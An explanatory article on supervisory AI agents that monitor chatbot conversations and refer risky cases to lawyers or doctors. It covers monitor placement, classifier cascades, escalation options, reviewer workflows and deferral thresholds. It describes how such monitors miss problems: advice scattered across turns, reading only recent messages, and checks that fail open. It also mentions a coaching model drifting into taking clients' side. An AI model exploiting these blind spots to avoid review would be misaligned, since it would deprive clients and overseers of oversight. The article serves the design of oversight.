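# Supervisory AI agents that monitor foundation models and refer cases to licensed professionals

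## What is a supervisory AI agent, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A supervisory AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that monitors another AI model's conversations and refers any that may contain a problem to a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser, who makes the final decision. Megan Ma and John Nay, both affiliated with CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, proposed the idea for legal work in January 2024. The problem it is meant to solve is that a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, more than a licensed professional can read. As a rule, only such a professional may take responsibility for advice on a person's own legal, medical or financial affairs.

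OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, from the company's own counts, that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that in the United States seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 20% use chatbots to get medical advice. If a doctor could check one conversation a minute for eight hours, reading one conversation from each of a single day's 40 million users would take about 83,000 doctors. Much of that reading would be wasted, since plenty of the questions don't need a doctor (nearly two million messages a week concern health insurance), and the hard part is finding the ones that do.

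### Models, agents and licences

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Nearly all the foundation models relevant here are large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They write fluently whether or not the content is true. In 2023, for example, a lawyer in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited court decisions that did not exist.

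An LLM agent is a program that calls an LLM, often several times with different instructions, and then acts on the output, such as by sending a message, closing a chat or putting a case in somebody's queue. In the kind of supervision discussed here, a primary model responds to the client or patient, while a separate supervisory agent reads the conversation and may attach a flag to mark that something in it could be wrong. Sending a flagged case to the reviewer, a licensed professional, is called escalation.

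Supervisory agents refer cases to licensed professionals because states reserve certain work for people who have passed their examinations and whom a board can discipline. In law, it is not always clear which work is reserved. Practising law without a licence is illegal in all 50 US states, according to Techstrong.ai's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Engaged in Unauthorized Practice of Law*, but the states define "practice of law" differently. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that the definition often comes down to whatever lawyers do. The usual distinction is between general information about the law and advice on one person's case.

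*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individualized medical advice more exactly, because it needed a Google chatbot to avoid giving any. The definition covers a diagnosis fitted to the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and a recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle change fitted to that patient's needs. The chatbot may therefore ask a woman how long she has had her cough, but may not tell her that it is probably bronchitis.

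Accountability is separate from skill. A model might well give a better answer than a tired doctor, but no medical board can bar it from practice. The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes US states as willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, so long as licensed humans remain accountable. A version of this principle is now California law. The law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, the state bars health facilities and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people.

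A company that offers a general chatbot can try to deal with these problems in its terms of use. OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to a Law360 report cited in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The insurer Nippon Life is suing the company anyway. It alleges that a woman who had dismissed her attorney filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. A supervisory agent is an attempt to bring a professional into the conversations that need one, which a clause in the terms of use does not do.

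### Ma and Nay's proposal

In 2023, an MIT task force concluded that lawyers' existing rules of conduct largely cover generative AI. The State Bar of California then adopted guidance specifying which acts would breach which duties. Ma and Nay proposed the approach in *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI in the Legal Profession* because they believed there was still no way to put these duties into effect while someone was typing into a chatbot.

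They took their model from driving. Discussion of self-driving cars, they write, began with broad questions of safety and liability and soon moved on to devices that alert a human driver to "take back the wheel". They argue that successful oversight in practice tends to combine three components: automated continuous monitoring, a system that flags or alerts, and defined guidelines for verification. They say little about the guidelines, which presumably cover what the human should check after an alert.

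A supervisory agent would act as an "intelligent alarm" for a chatbot. It would monitor exchanges in real time and do a first round of triage, sorting cases by urgency and risk to decide which reach a human and in what order. It would also identify the problem and the rule at stake so that an expert, who would still make the decision, could understand the case quickly and step in.

Doctors, investment advisers and lawyers owe duties of care to the people they serve, and people's trust in them depends on those duties. Ma and Nay therefore argue that agents could remove a barrier to deploying AI safely in medicine, financial planning and law by bringing in the right expert at the right moment. This argument relies on two premises that the article does not defend at length. The first is that a lack of oversight holds deployment back more than the quality of the answers does. The second is that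 an agent can tell which conversations need an expert; if it cannot, professionals become accountable for errors they were never shown.

### How far the driver's alarm carries

The driving research does not support the second premise. Ma and Nay cite *Advanced Alarm Method Based on Driver's State in Autonomous Vehicles* (Han and Ju, 2021), which reports a simulator experiment on drowsy and distracted drivers. When the automated driving failed, an alarm sounded and flashed, and drivers took an average of 4.15 seconds to regain control when drowsy and 5.63 when distracted. They noticed the sound more than the visual signal (4.44 against 3.60 on a five-point scale when drowsy, 4.58 against 3.92 when distracted). But the experimenters staged the failure, so the alarm was always right, and the experiment measured how people respond to a correct alarm. When an LLM invents a court decision, no alarm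 sounds unless something first detects the invention.

People also get used to alarms. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) describes 14 people who each drove a Tesla with partial automation for a month. Over some 12,000 miles with the system on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them with at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers learned how to keep the warnings from escalating. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each alert looking away or doing something else.

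The study included only fourteen drivers, so it is weak evidence about lawyers, but it gives a reason not to treat a quick response to a flag as proof that somebody has read the case. The wider concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The absence of a warning may well be the greater danger here, because a reviewer who trusts the agent will assume that every unflagged conversation is sound.

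### The demonstration

Ma and Nay illustrated the idea with a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. A supervisory agent reads each question and predicts whether it falls within that area. If it does not, the system sends the question and the chatbot's answer to a lawyer for review. A second agent ends the interaction when it detects a possible malicious attack, and a third does so when it detects, with at least moderate confidence, that the user has entered personal data. The interface labels whether text comes from a human or an AI.

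Only one of the four kinds of supervision, the scope check, refers anything to a professional, and that referral is what makes the proposal interesting. The checks for attacks and personal data are guardrails, automatic checks that block or rewrite a message without asking a human. The labels are a form of disclosure.

Even that one sorts questions by topic and does not judge answers. If a client asked about the right area of regulation and got an invented rule in reply, the exchange would pass every check in the demonstration, even though the article opens with a similar failure, the lawyer's ChatGPT brief. An answer that is correct but leaves out a filing deadline would also pass. Such errors of omission are harder to spot because there is no false sentence to find.

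Ma and Nay report no error rates, for the scope check or for anything else. Norm Ai (2025), Nay's company, later published a version of the article with an added sentence calling the case study "a simple illustration to make the concept concrete, not a full-fledged solution". That version also describes the agents as "predicting" whether an input is an attack or contains personal data, rather than "determining" it, as in the Stanford text. "Predicting" is the better word because the agents can wrongly flag an input or wrongly clear it.

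Three measures describe how accurate a supervisory agent is. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the agent flags. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that contain a problem, and it depends heavily on how common problems are. In an invented example, an agent with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 200 contain a serious error. It flags 180 of the 200 errors and also 490 of the 9,800 sound conversations. The reviewer now has 670 cases to read instead of 10,000, but only about 27% of them contain an error, and the other 20 errors go out unflagged. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those 20 errors are. Without figures like these, nobody can tell whether an agent that reduces the reviewer's workload is also missing too many errors.

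Nay also had a commercial interest in the idea from the start. The Stanford byline lists him as founder and CEO of Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for regulatory compliance, and the article cites the company's platform as an example of what task-specific agents can do. Stanford Law School's *Norm Ai joins Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX)* (2025) reports that the company has since become a corporate affiliate member of CodeX. In Norm Ai's *Legal AGI Lab*, Nay still argues that agents can already produce plausible work and that deployment requires "legal and compliance accountability". His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the missing error rates should come from someone without a financial stake in it.

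### Watching the lawyer instead of the model

In July 2024, Ma and Hutcheson's *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* presented an early prototype that instead monitors what a lawyer types into a generative AI tool. A client first sets preferences for how the firm may use and transfer data and how it may use generative AI. A small model then looks for behaviour by the lawyer that may conflict with those preferences. The plan was to train the model on the professional rules of conduct so that it could flag apparent breaches of confidentiality, attorney-client privilege or client consent, stop the text before it reaches the AI tool, and send it back to the lawyer for review.

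The model runs locally, which matters because a monitor on an outside server would have to receive the confidential text before it could flag an attempt to send that text off-site.

AI supervision in a law firm can therefore mean two things. An agent can monitor the model's answers to protect the client from bad advice, in which case the natural reviewer is a lawyer who had no part in the conversation. It can also monitor how the lawyer uses the model, to protect the client from the lawyer's carelessness. The reviewer then appears to be the same lawyer who made the mistake, which works as a reminder but is a weak check on someone who deliberately cuts corners, unless the firm also sends the flag to a colleague. The agent can tell whether a message contains a client's name by reading the text, but whether advice is sound depends on law and facts that may not appear in the conversation.

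Ma and Hutcheson report no tests either. They planned an open-source release and suggested a browser plug-in, to cover tools outside the firm's own platform. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025) have since considered what an agent might contribute to legal ethics inside a law firm. The answers of the primary model remain the main subject in what follows, since it is there that a professional has to answer for words she did not write. (Lawyers already owe a duty to supervise the nonlawyers who work under them, and how far it stretches to software is a question for the professional rules.)

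### Filters, second opinions and live watchers

A supervisory agent differs from a content filter in that it can refer cases that call for judgement to a licensed professional. The two are easy to confuse, partly because most supervisory agents contain a filter. Guardrails AI, a software library that Ma and Nay discuss, lets a developer specify what a model's output must look like and attempts a remedy when the output breaks the specification, for instance because it contains confidential information. A filter of this sort suits faults that a rule can describe in advance and a machine can fix alone.

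A supervisory agent checks every conversation, including those nobody doubts, and flags any that look wrong under a specific rule so that a person can review them. A second opinion, by contrast, is a new answer to the same question, sought when someone already doubts the first. The supervisory agent may ask another model for a new answer to help find mistakes, but that answer is meant to inform the reviewer, not to advise the client.

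A human who watches a conversation live can interrupt when she notices a problem, but she has to give it her full attention until it ends, which brings back the shortage that the agent was supposed to relieve. Vedadi and colleagues avoid this with asynchronous review, in which a physician reviews the case after the conversation but before any advice goes out. Their chatbot takes the patient's history while a separate guardrail agent checks each reply and removes any individualized advice. A physician then reads the case, edits the proposed diagnosis and plan, and either releases them to the patient or asks for a follow-up consultation.

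In that design, the physician sees every case and no agent selects them, so trials of it can test how well review works but not how well an agent chooses what to review. Ma and Nay's design does include selection. The lawyer receives the out-of-scope question along with the chatbot's answer, but their text does not say whether the client has already read that answer. If she has, the lawyer can only correct it. If the system holds the answer back, the client has to wait until a lawyer is free to read it.

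## How does a supervisory agent work, from the client's message to the professional's decision?

The monitor's position in the conversation determines whether the client reads a doubtful answer before the lawyer does. The monitor can check the client's message before the primary model receives it, or the draft answer before the client sees it. It can also run alongside the conversation without delaying it, or review the transcript afterward. A firm may need more than one of these positions, because each misses different errors.

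### Where the monitor sits

Only a check on the incoming message can keep confidential text from reaching the primary model, as Ma and Hutcheson's prototype is meant to do. Such a check can also send an urgent case to a human before any model replies. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system for patients who have left hospital, in which a router sorts every incoming message. Chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis and suicidal thoughts go straight to a clinician. Billing questions go to office staff, malicious or empty messages end the session, and only routine follow-up questions reach the chatbot. The developers hard-coded the urgent signs so that a model's misreading could not delay these cases, though a fixed list would presumably miss a patient who describes a heart attack as bad indigestion.

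The client has to wait for this check to finish before the primary model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* suggests running the two in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. But the primary model then receives the message before the check is finished, so this doesn't help when the concern is confidentiality. An input check also cannot catch a wrong answer, because the primary model hasn't answered yet.

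A check on the finished draft can compare the answer with the question and everything said earlier, and it can stop a false statement before it reaches the client. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, but a full check requires holding the text back until the answer is complete, so the client waits longer. OpenAI's Guardrails software library offers developers both options, labeling streaming "fast" and holding the text back, or blocking, "slow". *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that if the text is streamed, a check of the complete response may not finish until after the offending words have reached the client.

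Some monitors check an answer while the model is still writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that its monitor detected over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens, the word fragments a model generates. That test covered harmful content in general. A legal mistake can appear in the last sentence, and a monitor can't tell that an answer omits a filing deadline until the answer is complete. For advice on a person's own case, checking the whole draft before the client sees it seems worth the extra seconds.

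An observer that runs alongside the conversation adds no delay. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, a tutorial from a company that makes software for voice agents, shows how to build one for a ride-share support line. While the primary model keeps talking, a second, more capable LLM reads what the caller has said. If it detects a threat or an emergency, the program adds an instruction to the primary model's context, and the primary model can act on it in its next reply. The observer can limit a harm that builds up over several turns, but it cannot stop a harmful reply before the caller hears it. LiveKit's version also reads only the last ten things the caller said and none of the agent's replies. This works for detecting a caller in danger, but a law firm using the design to supervise legal advice would need the observer to read the agent's replies.

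*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between blocking and observing. A safety model assesses each client message while the coaching model writes its reply, and the system delivers the reply only if the safety model finds no serious risk. The client waits longer only when the safety check takes longer than writing the reply. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company that employs three of the paper's five authors, has used this design in about 350,000 conversations between therapy clients and an AI coach.

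Once a conversation has ended, nobody is waiting for a reply, so the monitor can use the slowest and most thorough model available. Replicant's *Balancing the tradeoffs of supervisor LLMs in real-time conversations* describes a check after every call its phone agents handle. If the check finds a problem, Replicant notifies the business that runs the line and looks for a remedy. How much a remedy helps depends on the error. A firm can still phone a client who was told she had 60 days to appeal when she had 30, but a patient may already have taken the wrong dose. Asynchronous review avoids this because it takes place before any advice goes out.

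### Rules, classifiers and written standards

Fixed rules suit questions that a program can settle by looking something up. If a draft cites a provision, the program can search the official text for it and flag the citation if the provision doesn't exist. A similar search in a database of judgments would have exposed the false citations in *Mata v. Avianca*. But a search cannot show that a real provision supports the sentence that cites it.

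A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as compliant and non-compliant. It is fast and takes little compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, without access to its text, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. The examples also limit what it can detect. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on material generated from Chinese financial regulations because existing models, built around general categories of harm, miss breaches of specific financial rules.

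An LLM can instead read a written standard together with the conversation and return a verdict with reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run, works this way. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a standard contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and borderline examples. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to manual review. The law is full of such words, so a standard that follows it faithfully would probably leave many cases for a human to review.

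Another way to make a standard usable is to break it into yes-or-no questions. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) asks, for instance, whether a response presents its conclusions as beyond dispute in a field where a qualified expert should remain responsible. It also asks whether the response encourages the user to verify the information or consult a professional, though a chatbot could pass that test by adding the same sentence to every reply.

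The wording of the monitor's instructions also matters. *ReguSim* (2026), which evaluates LLM agents on financial compliance, prompts the monitor to treat a trader's rationale only as a claim to check against the rules and the state of the portfolio. The monitor must then return a decision on the order, the type of problem, a confidence score, its reasoning and the evidence. The same caution applies when a chatbot's draft comes with a fluent explanation, because a monitor that simply accepts the explanation adds nothing.

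A verdict that comes with reasons is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it warns in its guide that adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. Replicant prefers a team of supervisors, each looking for a narrow set of errors, to a single model that has to rule out every error quickly.

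### Why a sound message can belong to an unsound conversation

"Ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for a sore back" is sound advice unless the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A monitor that checks one message at a time will approve this advice even if the patient mentioned warfarin ten messages earlier.

A conversation can also amount to advice even if no single sentence in it gives any. In *Between the Lines*, a study by staff of the asset manager BlackRock, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write conversations in which individually harmless replies add up to an investment recommendation. An LLM then judged whether each whole conversation contained advice. Without examples, it detected 54% of this scattered advice in five-turn conversations and 42% in ten-turn ones. It detected 92% and 75% when the conversation escalated step by step towards an open recommendation. With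 six labelled examples similar to the case at hand, its results on scattered advice rose to 83% and 84%.

An LLM also supplied the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with a model rather than with a securities lawyer. The study reports only the share of advice detected, not the rate of false alarms. Still, the judge missed about half of the scattered advice even though it had the full conversation, so access to the transcript is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues add that the judge was often highly confident when it was wrong about these conversations, which is a reason not to treat a high confidence score as decisive.

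A monitor does worse still when it reads only the latest messages. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested one LLM on scam conversations. The model caught 60.9% of the scams when it read only the last six messages, against 96.9% when it read everything. A version that kept a running summary missed two scams, compared with four for the full-transcript version, and had far less text to process. But scams probably leave more traces than a subtle legal error does, and a summary could easily drop the one mention of warfarin.

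The primary model may do better when it is given less of the earlier conversation. Clinicians who reviewed Grow Therapy's conversations noticed that the coaching model kept taking the client's side in quarrels with other people. Scult and colleagues traced part of the problem to the amount of earlier conversation available to the model, and the company reduced it. A monitor would still need the whole record to detect that sort of drift.

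### Putting a cheap check in front of a slow one

Reading every transcript with a large model is expensive, so developers often screen conversations with a small one first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to block dangerous requests. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one that costs roughly three times as much to run. Together, they cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on every exchange (1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43).

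The small classifier must catch most real problems, because the larger one never receives the cases it doesn't flag. It can flag some cases wrongly, since the larger one can clear them. If, hypothetically, the first check catches 95% of real problems and the second confirms 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

A second check can also be used mainly to reduce false alarms. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), a single LLM was too quick to label slang and jokes as harassment, so a second LLM reconsidered only the flagged messages, with the 50 preceding messages as context. This design leaves less work for whoever handles the flags, but it cannot catch harassment that the first LLM missed.

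### What the system can do about a flag

| Response | What the client gets | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The draft as written | No check has raised a doubt | An undetected error goes out |
| Rewrite | A changed reply that no human has read | A missing standard disclosure, a stray personal detail | The new wording is wrong too |
| Correct on the next turn | The original reply, then a correction | A slip in a live call | The client acts before the correction comes |
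| Hold for review | A notice, then a reply that the reviewer has approved | Advice on the client's own case | The wait does harm |
| Hand over | A human who takes over the conversation | Danger, distress, a client who asks for a person | Nobody is there |
| End the conversation | A closing message, ideally with other sources of help | Attacks on the system | Someone in need loses contact |

Rewriting an answer works best when the right wording already exists. Norm Ai's *Supervisory AI* describes a product that can halt an interaction, modify an answer, verify it against regulatory sources or "enrich" it with a required disclosure. A program can add a missing disclosure because the wording is fixed, but someone has to work out what a warning about the client's own circumstances should say.

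In LiveKit's design, the observer relies on the primary model to hand over a case. It adds an instruction to use the escalation tool, and the handover can fail if the primary model doesn't follow it. The program adds each type of instruction only once per call, so it won't repeat one that the model didn't follow. A supervisory agent for professional work should be able to put a case in the reviewer's queue without the primary model's help.

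Grow Therapy matches the response to the level of concern. If a client mentions conflict at home, the coach may ask whether she feels safe and suggest people to contact. If she expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line number and notifies her therapist, who later decides whether to restore access. Stopping a conversation can also do harm. Scult and colleagues report that the system at first also interrupted people who described panic-like symptoms and sent them to crisis resources, until reviewers noticed and the company adjusted the thresholds.

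### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the whole transcript, the passage at issue, the rule concerned, the draft answer and the reason for the flag. OpenAI's guide suggests that the model return rule numbers and a rationale of a sentence or two. A busy lawyer will not read much more than that. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation*, which describes the company's customer-service agents, says that every flagged conversation links to its transcript. The reviewer needs this link because the agent may have flagged the wrong sentence. Showing the reviewer the conversation before the agent's reasoning would let her form her own view first, but it would slow her down.

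She must also be able to approve the draft, change it, replace it or ask the client a question, and the system must send nothing until she has acted. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes medical agents that prepare orders and messages and queue them for a clinician's sign-off. The survey also warns that systems made of many tools often keep no continuous record from one step to the next, which makes a failure hard to reconstruct. A useful log therefore includes the checks that found nothing, because an investigator would start with those entries if a bad answer went out unflagged.

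### While the client waits

The client should know that a person is checking the answer, when to expect it and what to do if the matter is urgent. This is easy for short delays. Replicant's phone agents may ask a caller to hold briefly while a slower check runs. The company considers this acceptable if it happens rarely and the agent explains the delay.

When the primary model in LiveKit's sample program uses the escalation tool, the tool records the emergency and returns a message that a specialist will call back within two minutes. The sample code doesn't check whether a specialist is on duty. The program is only a tutorial, but a company that copied the message without having specialists available to call back would be misleading someone in danger.

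Some services set the reviewer a time limit. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Alan Health requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. A service with such a limit needs a rule for when the reviewer misses it. The system can pass the case to a second reviewer, give general information only, or keep holding the answer and tell the client. It should not release the draft, because that would treat the reviewer's absence as approval, most often on the busiest days. Holding the answer can harm a client who must file a document the next day, so the notice of the delay should include a way to reach a human directly. In an emergency, the client needs help that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as the crisis line that Grow Therapy displays.

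The monitor can also fail. If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library cannot run, the software by default continues as if the check had found nothing, which the documentation calls "fail-safe". LiveKit's sample observer does much the same when it cannot read its LLM's verdict. This keeps a shopping assistant online, but for advice that a professional must answer for, it would be safer to treat a failed check as a flag.

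### One question, step by step

In this invented case, a law firm runs a chatbot that answers investment advisers' questions about US advertising rules. A compliance manager at one adviser asks what disclosure a client testimonial needs and gets a sound answer. She then mentions that the marketing associate who posted a testimonial online also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in March about the adviser's performance figures. At 10:02 she asks, "Can we dismiss her for posting it without the disclosure?"

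1. **Input check.** A small model on the firm's own server looks for names, account numbers and signs of an attack. It finds none and passes the message on.
2. **Draft.** The primary model writes that Rule 206(4)-1, the SEC's marketing rule, requires a disclosure with a testimonial. It adds that most US employment is at will, "so you may dismiss her for this breach". The client sees only that an answer is on its way.
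3. **Fixed rule.** A program looks up Rule 206(4)-1 and finds that it exists.
4. **Classifier.** A cheap classifier puts the probability that the question concerns advertising rules at 0.55. The firm sends anything below 0.90 to a slower check.
5. **Written standard.** An LLM reads the whole conversation against the firm's standard. It returns two breaches: the question is about employment law, and the draft ignores a fact that the client supplied.
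6. **Response.** The system holds the draft and puts the case in an employment lawyer's queue.

The client now reads: "Your question involves employment law, so a lawyer will check the answer before you see it. You should hear from us by 2 p.m. Please don't act on the dismissal before then. If it can't wait, call the duty lawyer on the number below." If nobody has opened the case by 1 p.m., the system will alert a second lawyer. The lawyer receives this file:

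| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The full conversation, with the message about the SEC highlighted |
| Draft answer | Full text, unsent |
| Passage at issue | "so you may dismiss her for this breach" |
| Rules concerned | Firm standard 2: advertising rules only. Firm standard 5: take account of facts the client has given |
| Reason for the flag | Employment question. The associate has reported the firm to the SEC, so a dismissal may look like retaliation |
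| Reply due | 2 p.m. |

The lawyer keeps the draft's point about the disclosure and removes its conclusion. Her reply reads: "Please don't dismiss her yet. You should correct or take down the post today. But she has reported the firm to the SEC, and federal law prohibits retaliation against people who do that. Whether a dismissal would count as retaliation depends on facts we should discuss. Are you free at 3 p.m.?" The interface labels the reply as a lawyer's work, and the system saves the following log entry:

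| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Input check | Clear |
| 10:02:11 | Primary model | Draft 1, unsent |
| 10:02:12 | Citation lookup | Provision exists |
| 10:02:12 | Scope classifier | 0.55, on to slower check |
| 10:02:19 | LLM check, standard version 12 | Breaches of 2 and 5 |
| 10:02:20 | Response | Hold, notice to client |
| 11:40 | Reviewer | Case open |
| 11:52 | Reviewer | Conclusion replaced, reason "retaliation risk" |
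| 11:53 | Release | Lawyer's reply, draft 1 kept on file |

The scope check in Ma and Nay's demonstration would probably have sent this question to a lawyer too. If the manager had instead asked what the marketing rule requires a firm to do about such a post, the classifier would probably have released the draft. The slower LLM would then never have compared any advice to discipline the associate with the message about the SEC.

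## How should the agent decide what to send to a human?

The hypothetical law firm sent a question to a slower check whenever its classifier's score fell below 0.90. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a bad answer would do, how much a review costs and how often the reviewer would correct it.

### The referral threshold

Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being harmful, and a harmful answer that reaches the client costs *L* on average. If the system releases the answer, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Sending it to a reviewer costs *c*, which covers her time and whatever the delay costs the client. She corrects a harmful answer with probability *h*, so an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* remains. Review is worth its cost when

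*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*hL*).

Suppose a review costs $20 (six minutes at $200 an hour), a harmful answer causes a $5,000 loss, and the reviewer corrects 80% of harmful answers. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of harm exceeds 20/(0.8 × 5,000), or 0.5%. The firm should therefore refer even an answer that has a 99% chance of being sound. Referring only answers that are more likely wrong than right would put the threshold at 50%, a hundred times too high.

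The threshold falls as the possible harm grows. It is 25% if the worst outcome is a misquoted $100 fee, but about one in 8,000 if the client could lose a $200,000 claim by missing a deadline. The agent therefore has to estimate both how likely an error is and how bad it would be, and Ma and Nay's topic check estimates neither. Some harms, such as a death, have no price that everyone would accept, so a clinic may prefer to refer every case of that kind.

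Reviewers also introduce errors. Let *s* be the chance that a reviewer turns a sound answer into a harmful one, causing the same loss *L*. Review then adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L*, and the threshold becomes (*c*/*L* + *s*)/(*h* + *s*). If the reviewer makes one sound answer in a hundred harmful, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. It would still be 1.2% if her time were free, so sending her every answer would do harm.

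The threshold for referral depends a good deal on whether the reviewer checks the draft or starts again. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior LLM agent that can hand its task to a senior one, whose answer replaces the junior's and is right with probability *q*. In the notation above, the junior should hand over a finished answer when *p* exceeds (1 − *q*) + *c*/*L*. With *q* at 0.8 and the same costs, the threshold is 20.4%. A reviewer who fixes 80% of bad drafts and leaves good ones alone is far more useful than one who ignores the draft and is right 80% of the time.

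### Learning where the expert is better

The formula treats *h* as one number, but a reviewer may be excellent on tax and poor on immigration. Researchers who study learning to defer try to learn such differences from data. Their work grew out of the reject option, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970. A classifier with this option incurs a fixed penalty for declining a case, so it answers only when it is confident enough that the expected penalty for answering is lower.

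Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with the strengths and weaknesses of a particular expert. In their system, a classifier predicts the answer and a "rejector" decides whether to defer to the expert instead. If the only aim is to avoid errors, the best possible rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. It therefore doesn't defer a case that is hard for the classifier if the expert is even more likely to get it wrong.

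Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule for deferring together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. Each training example contains the case, the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training always rewards the model for choosing the correct answer, and also rewards it for choosing "defer" if the expert was right. Training them together lets a model of limited size focus on cases where the expert is weak, because its mistakes on cases it will hand over matter little.

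In one of their tests, the expert was a simulated annotator based on real people's labels for small photographs, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system of classifier and annotator was right 96.3% of the time. The classifier labeled about half of the images and got 99.2% of those right. A system whose classifier was trained separately, and which then compared the classifier's confidence with the expert's, reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

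Most of the other experts in the study were artificial, such as one that classified some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. Healthcare IT News reported in 2020 that the researchers had not yet tried the system with human experts, and that it would need some training on each new expert's strengths and weaknesses. The study is good evidence that the method can find a clear pattern in an expert's errors when one exists, but lawyers' errors may follow a less clear pattern.

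Mozannar and Sontag also found that the way cases are divided between a model and an expert can increase bias. In a test on offensive tweets, they measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but it grew to 0.449 when a rule based on confidence divided the tweets between them. A firm can't assume that adding a fair reviewer makes the whole system fair, because the agent may send her cases from the group that needs her review less.

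### Deferral when the model is already built

A law firm that rents an LLM over the internet cannot retrain it to work with its lawyers, and *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) calls such retraining impractical for large models used this way. A supervisory agent instead leaves the model fixed and learns only the rule for handing over cases, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes as two-stage learning to defer.

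Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a rule for deciding which cases to send to a human in content moderation, where an LLM judges whether a post or video breaks a policy. They trained a small second model to predict whether the LLM's verdict was correct, using the probabilities the LLM gave to each verdict, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They tested it on about 900 text judgements by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. The second model sent 148 of the judgements to a human, while the best simple measure, the gap between the LLM's two most probable verdicts, sent 331. Given one correct and one wrong verdict, the second model ranked the correct one higher 93% of the time, against 84% for the simple measure. On videos the gains were smaller, and for some LLMs there were none.

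The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $38 with the second model, $132 with the simple measure and $127 with no review. But their formula double-counts the saving when a moderator catches an error, because it leaves out the loss and then also subtracts it. At the study's prices, 148 reviews would cost about $80, before counting any missed errors. A review also costs 64% as much as an error, so a referral saves money only if the LLM is probably wrong. That ratio is very different for legal or medical advice, so a moderation cutoff shouldn't be reused there.

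Their system also records why the LLM was unsure. Cases with too little evidence go to senior moderators, while gaps in the policy lead to changes in the guidelines. In a law firm, missing evidence often means the client hasn't mentioned something, and the easiest remedy is to ask her.

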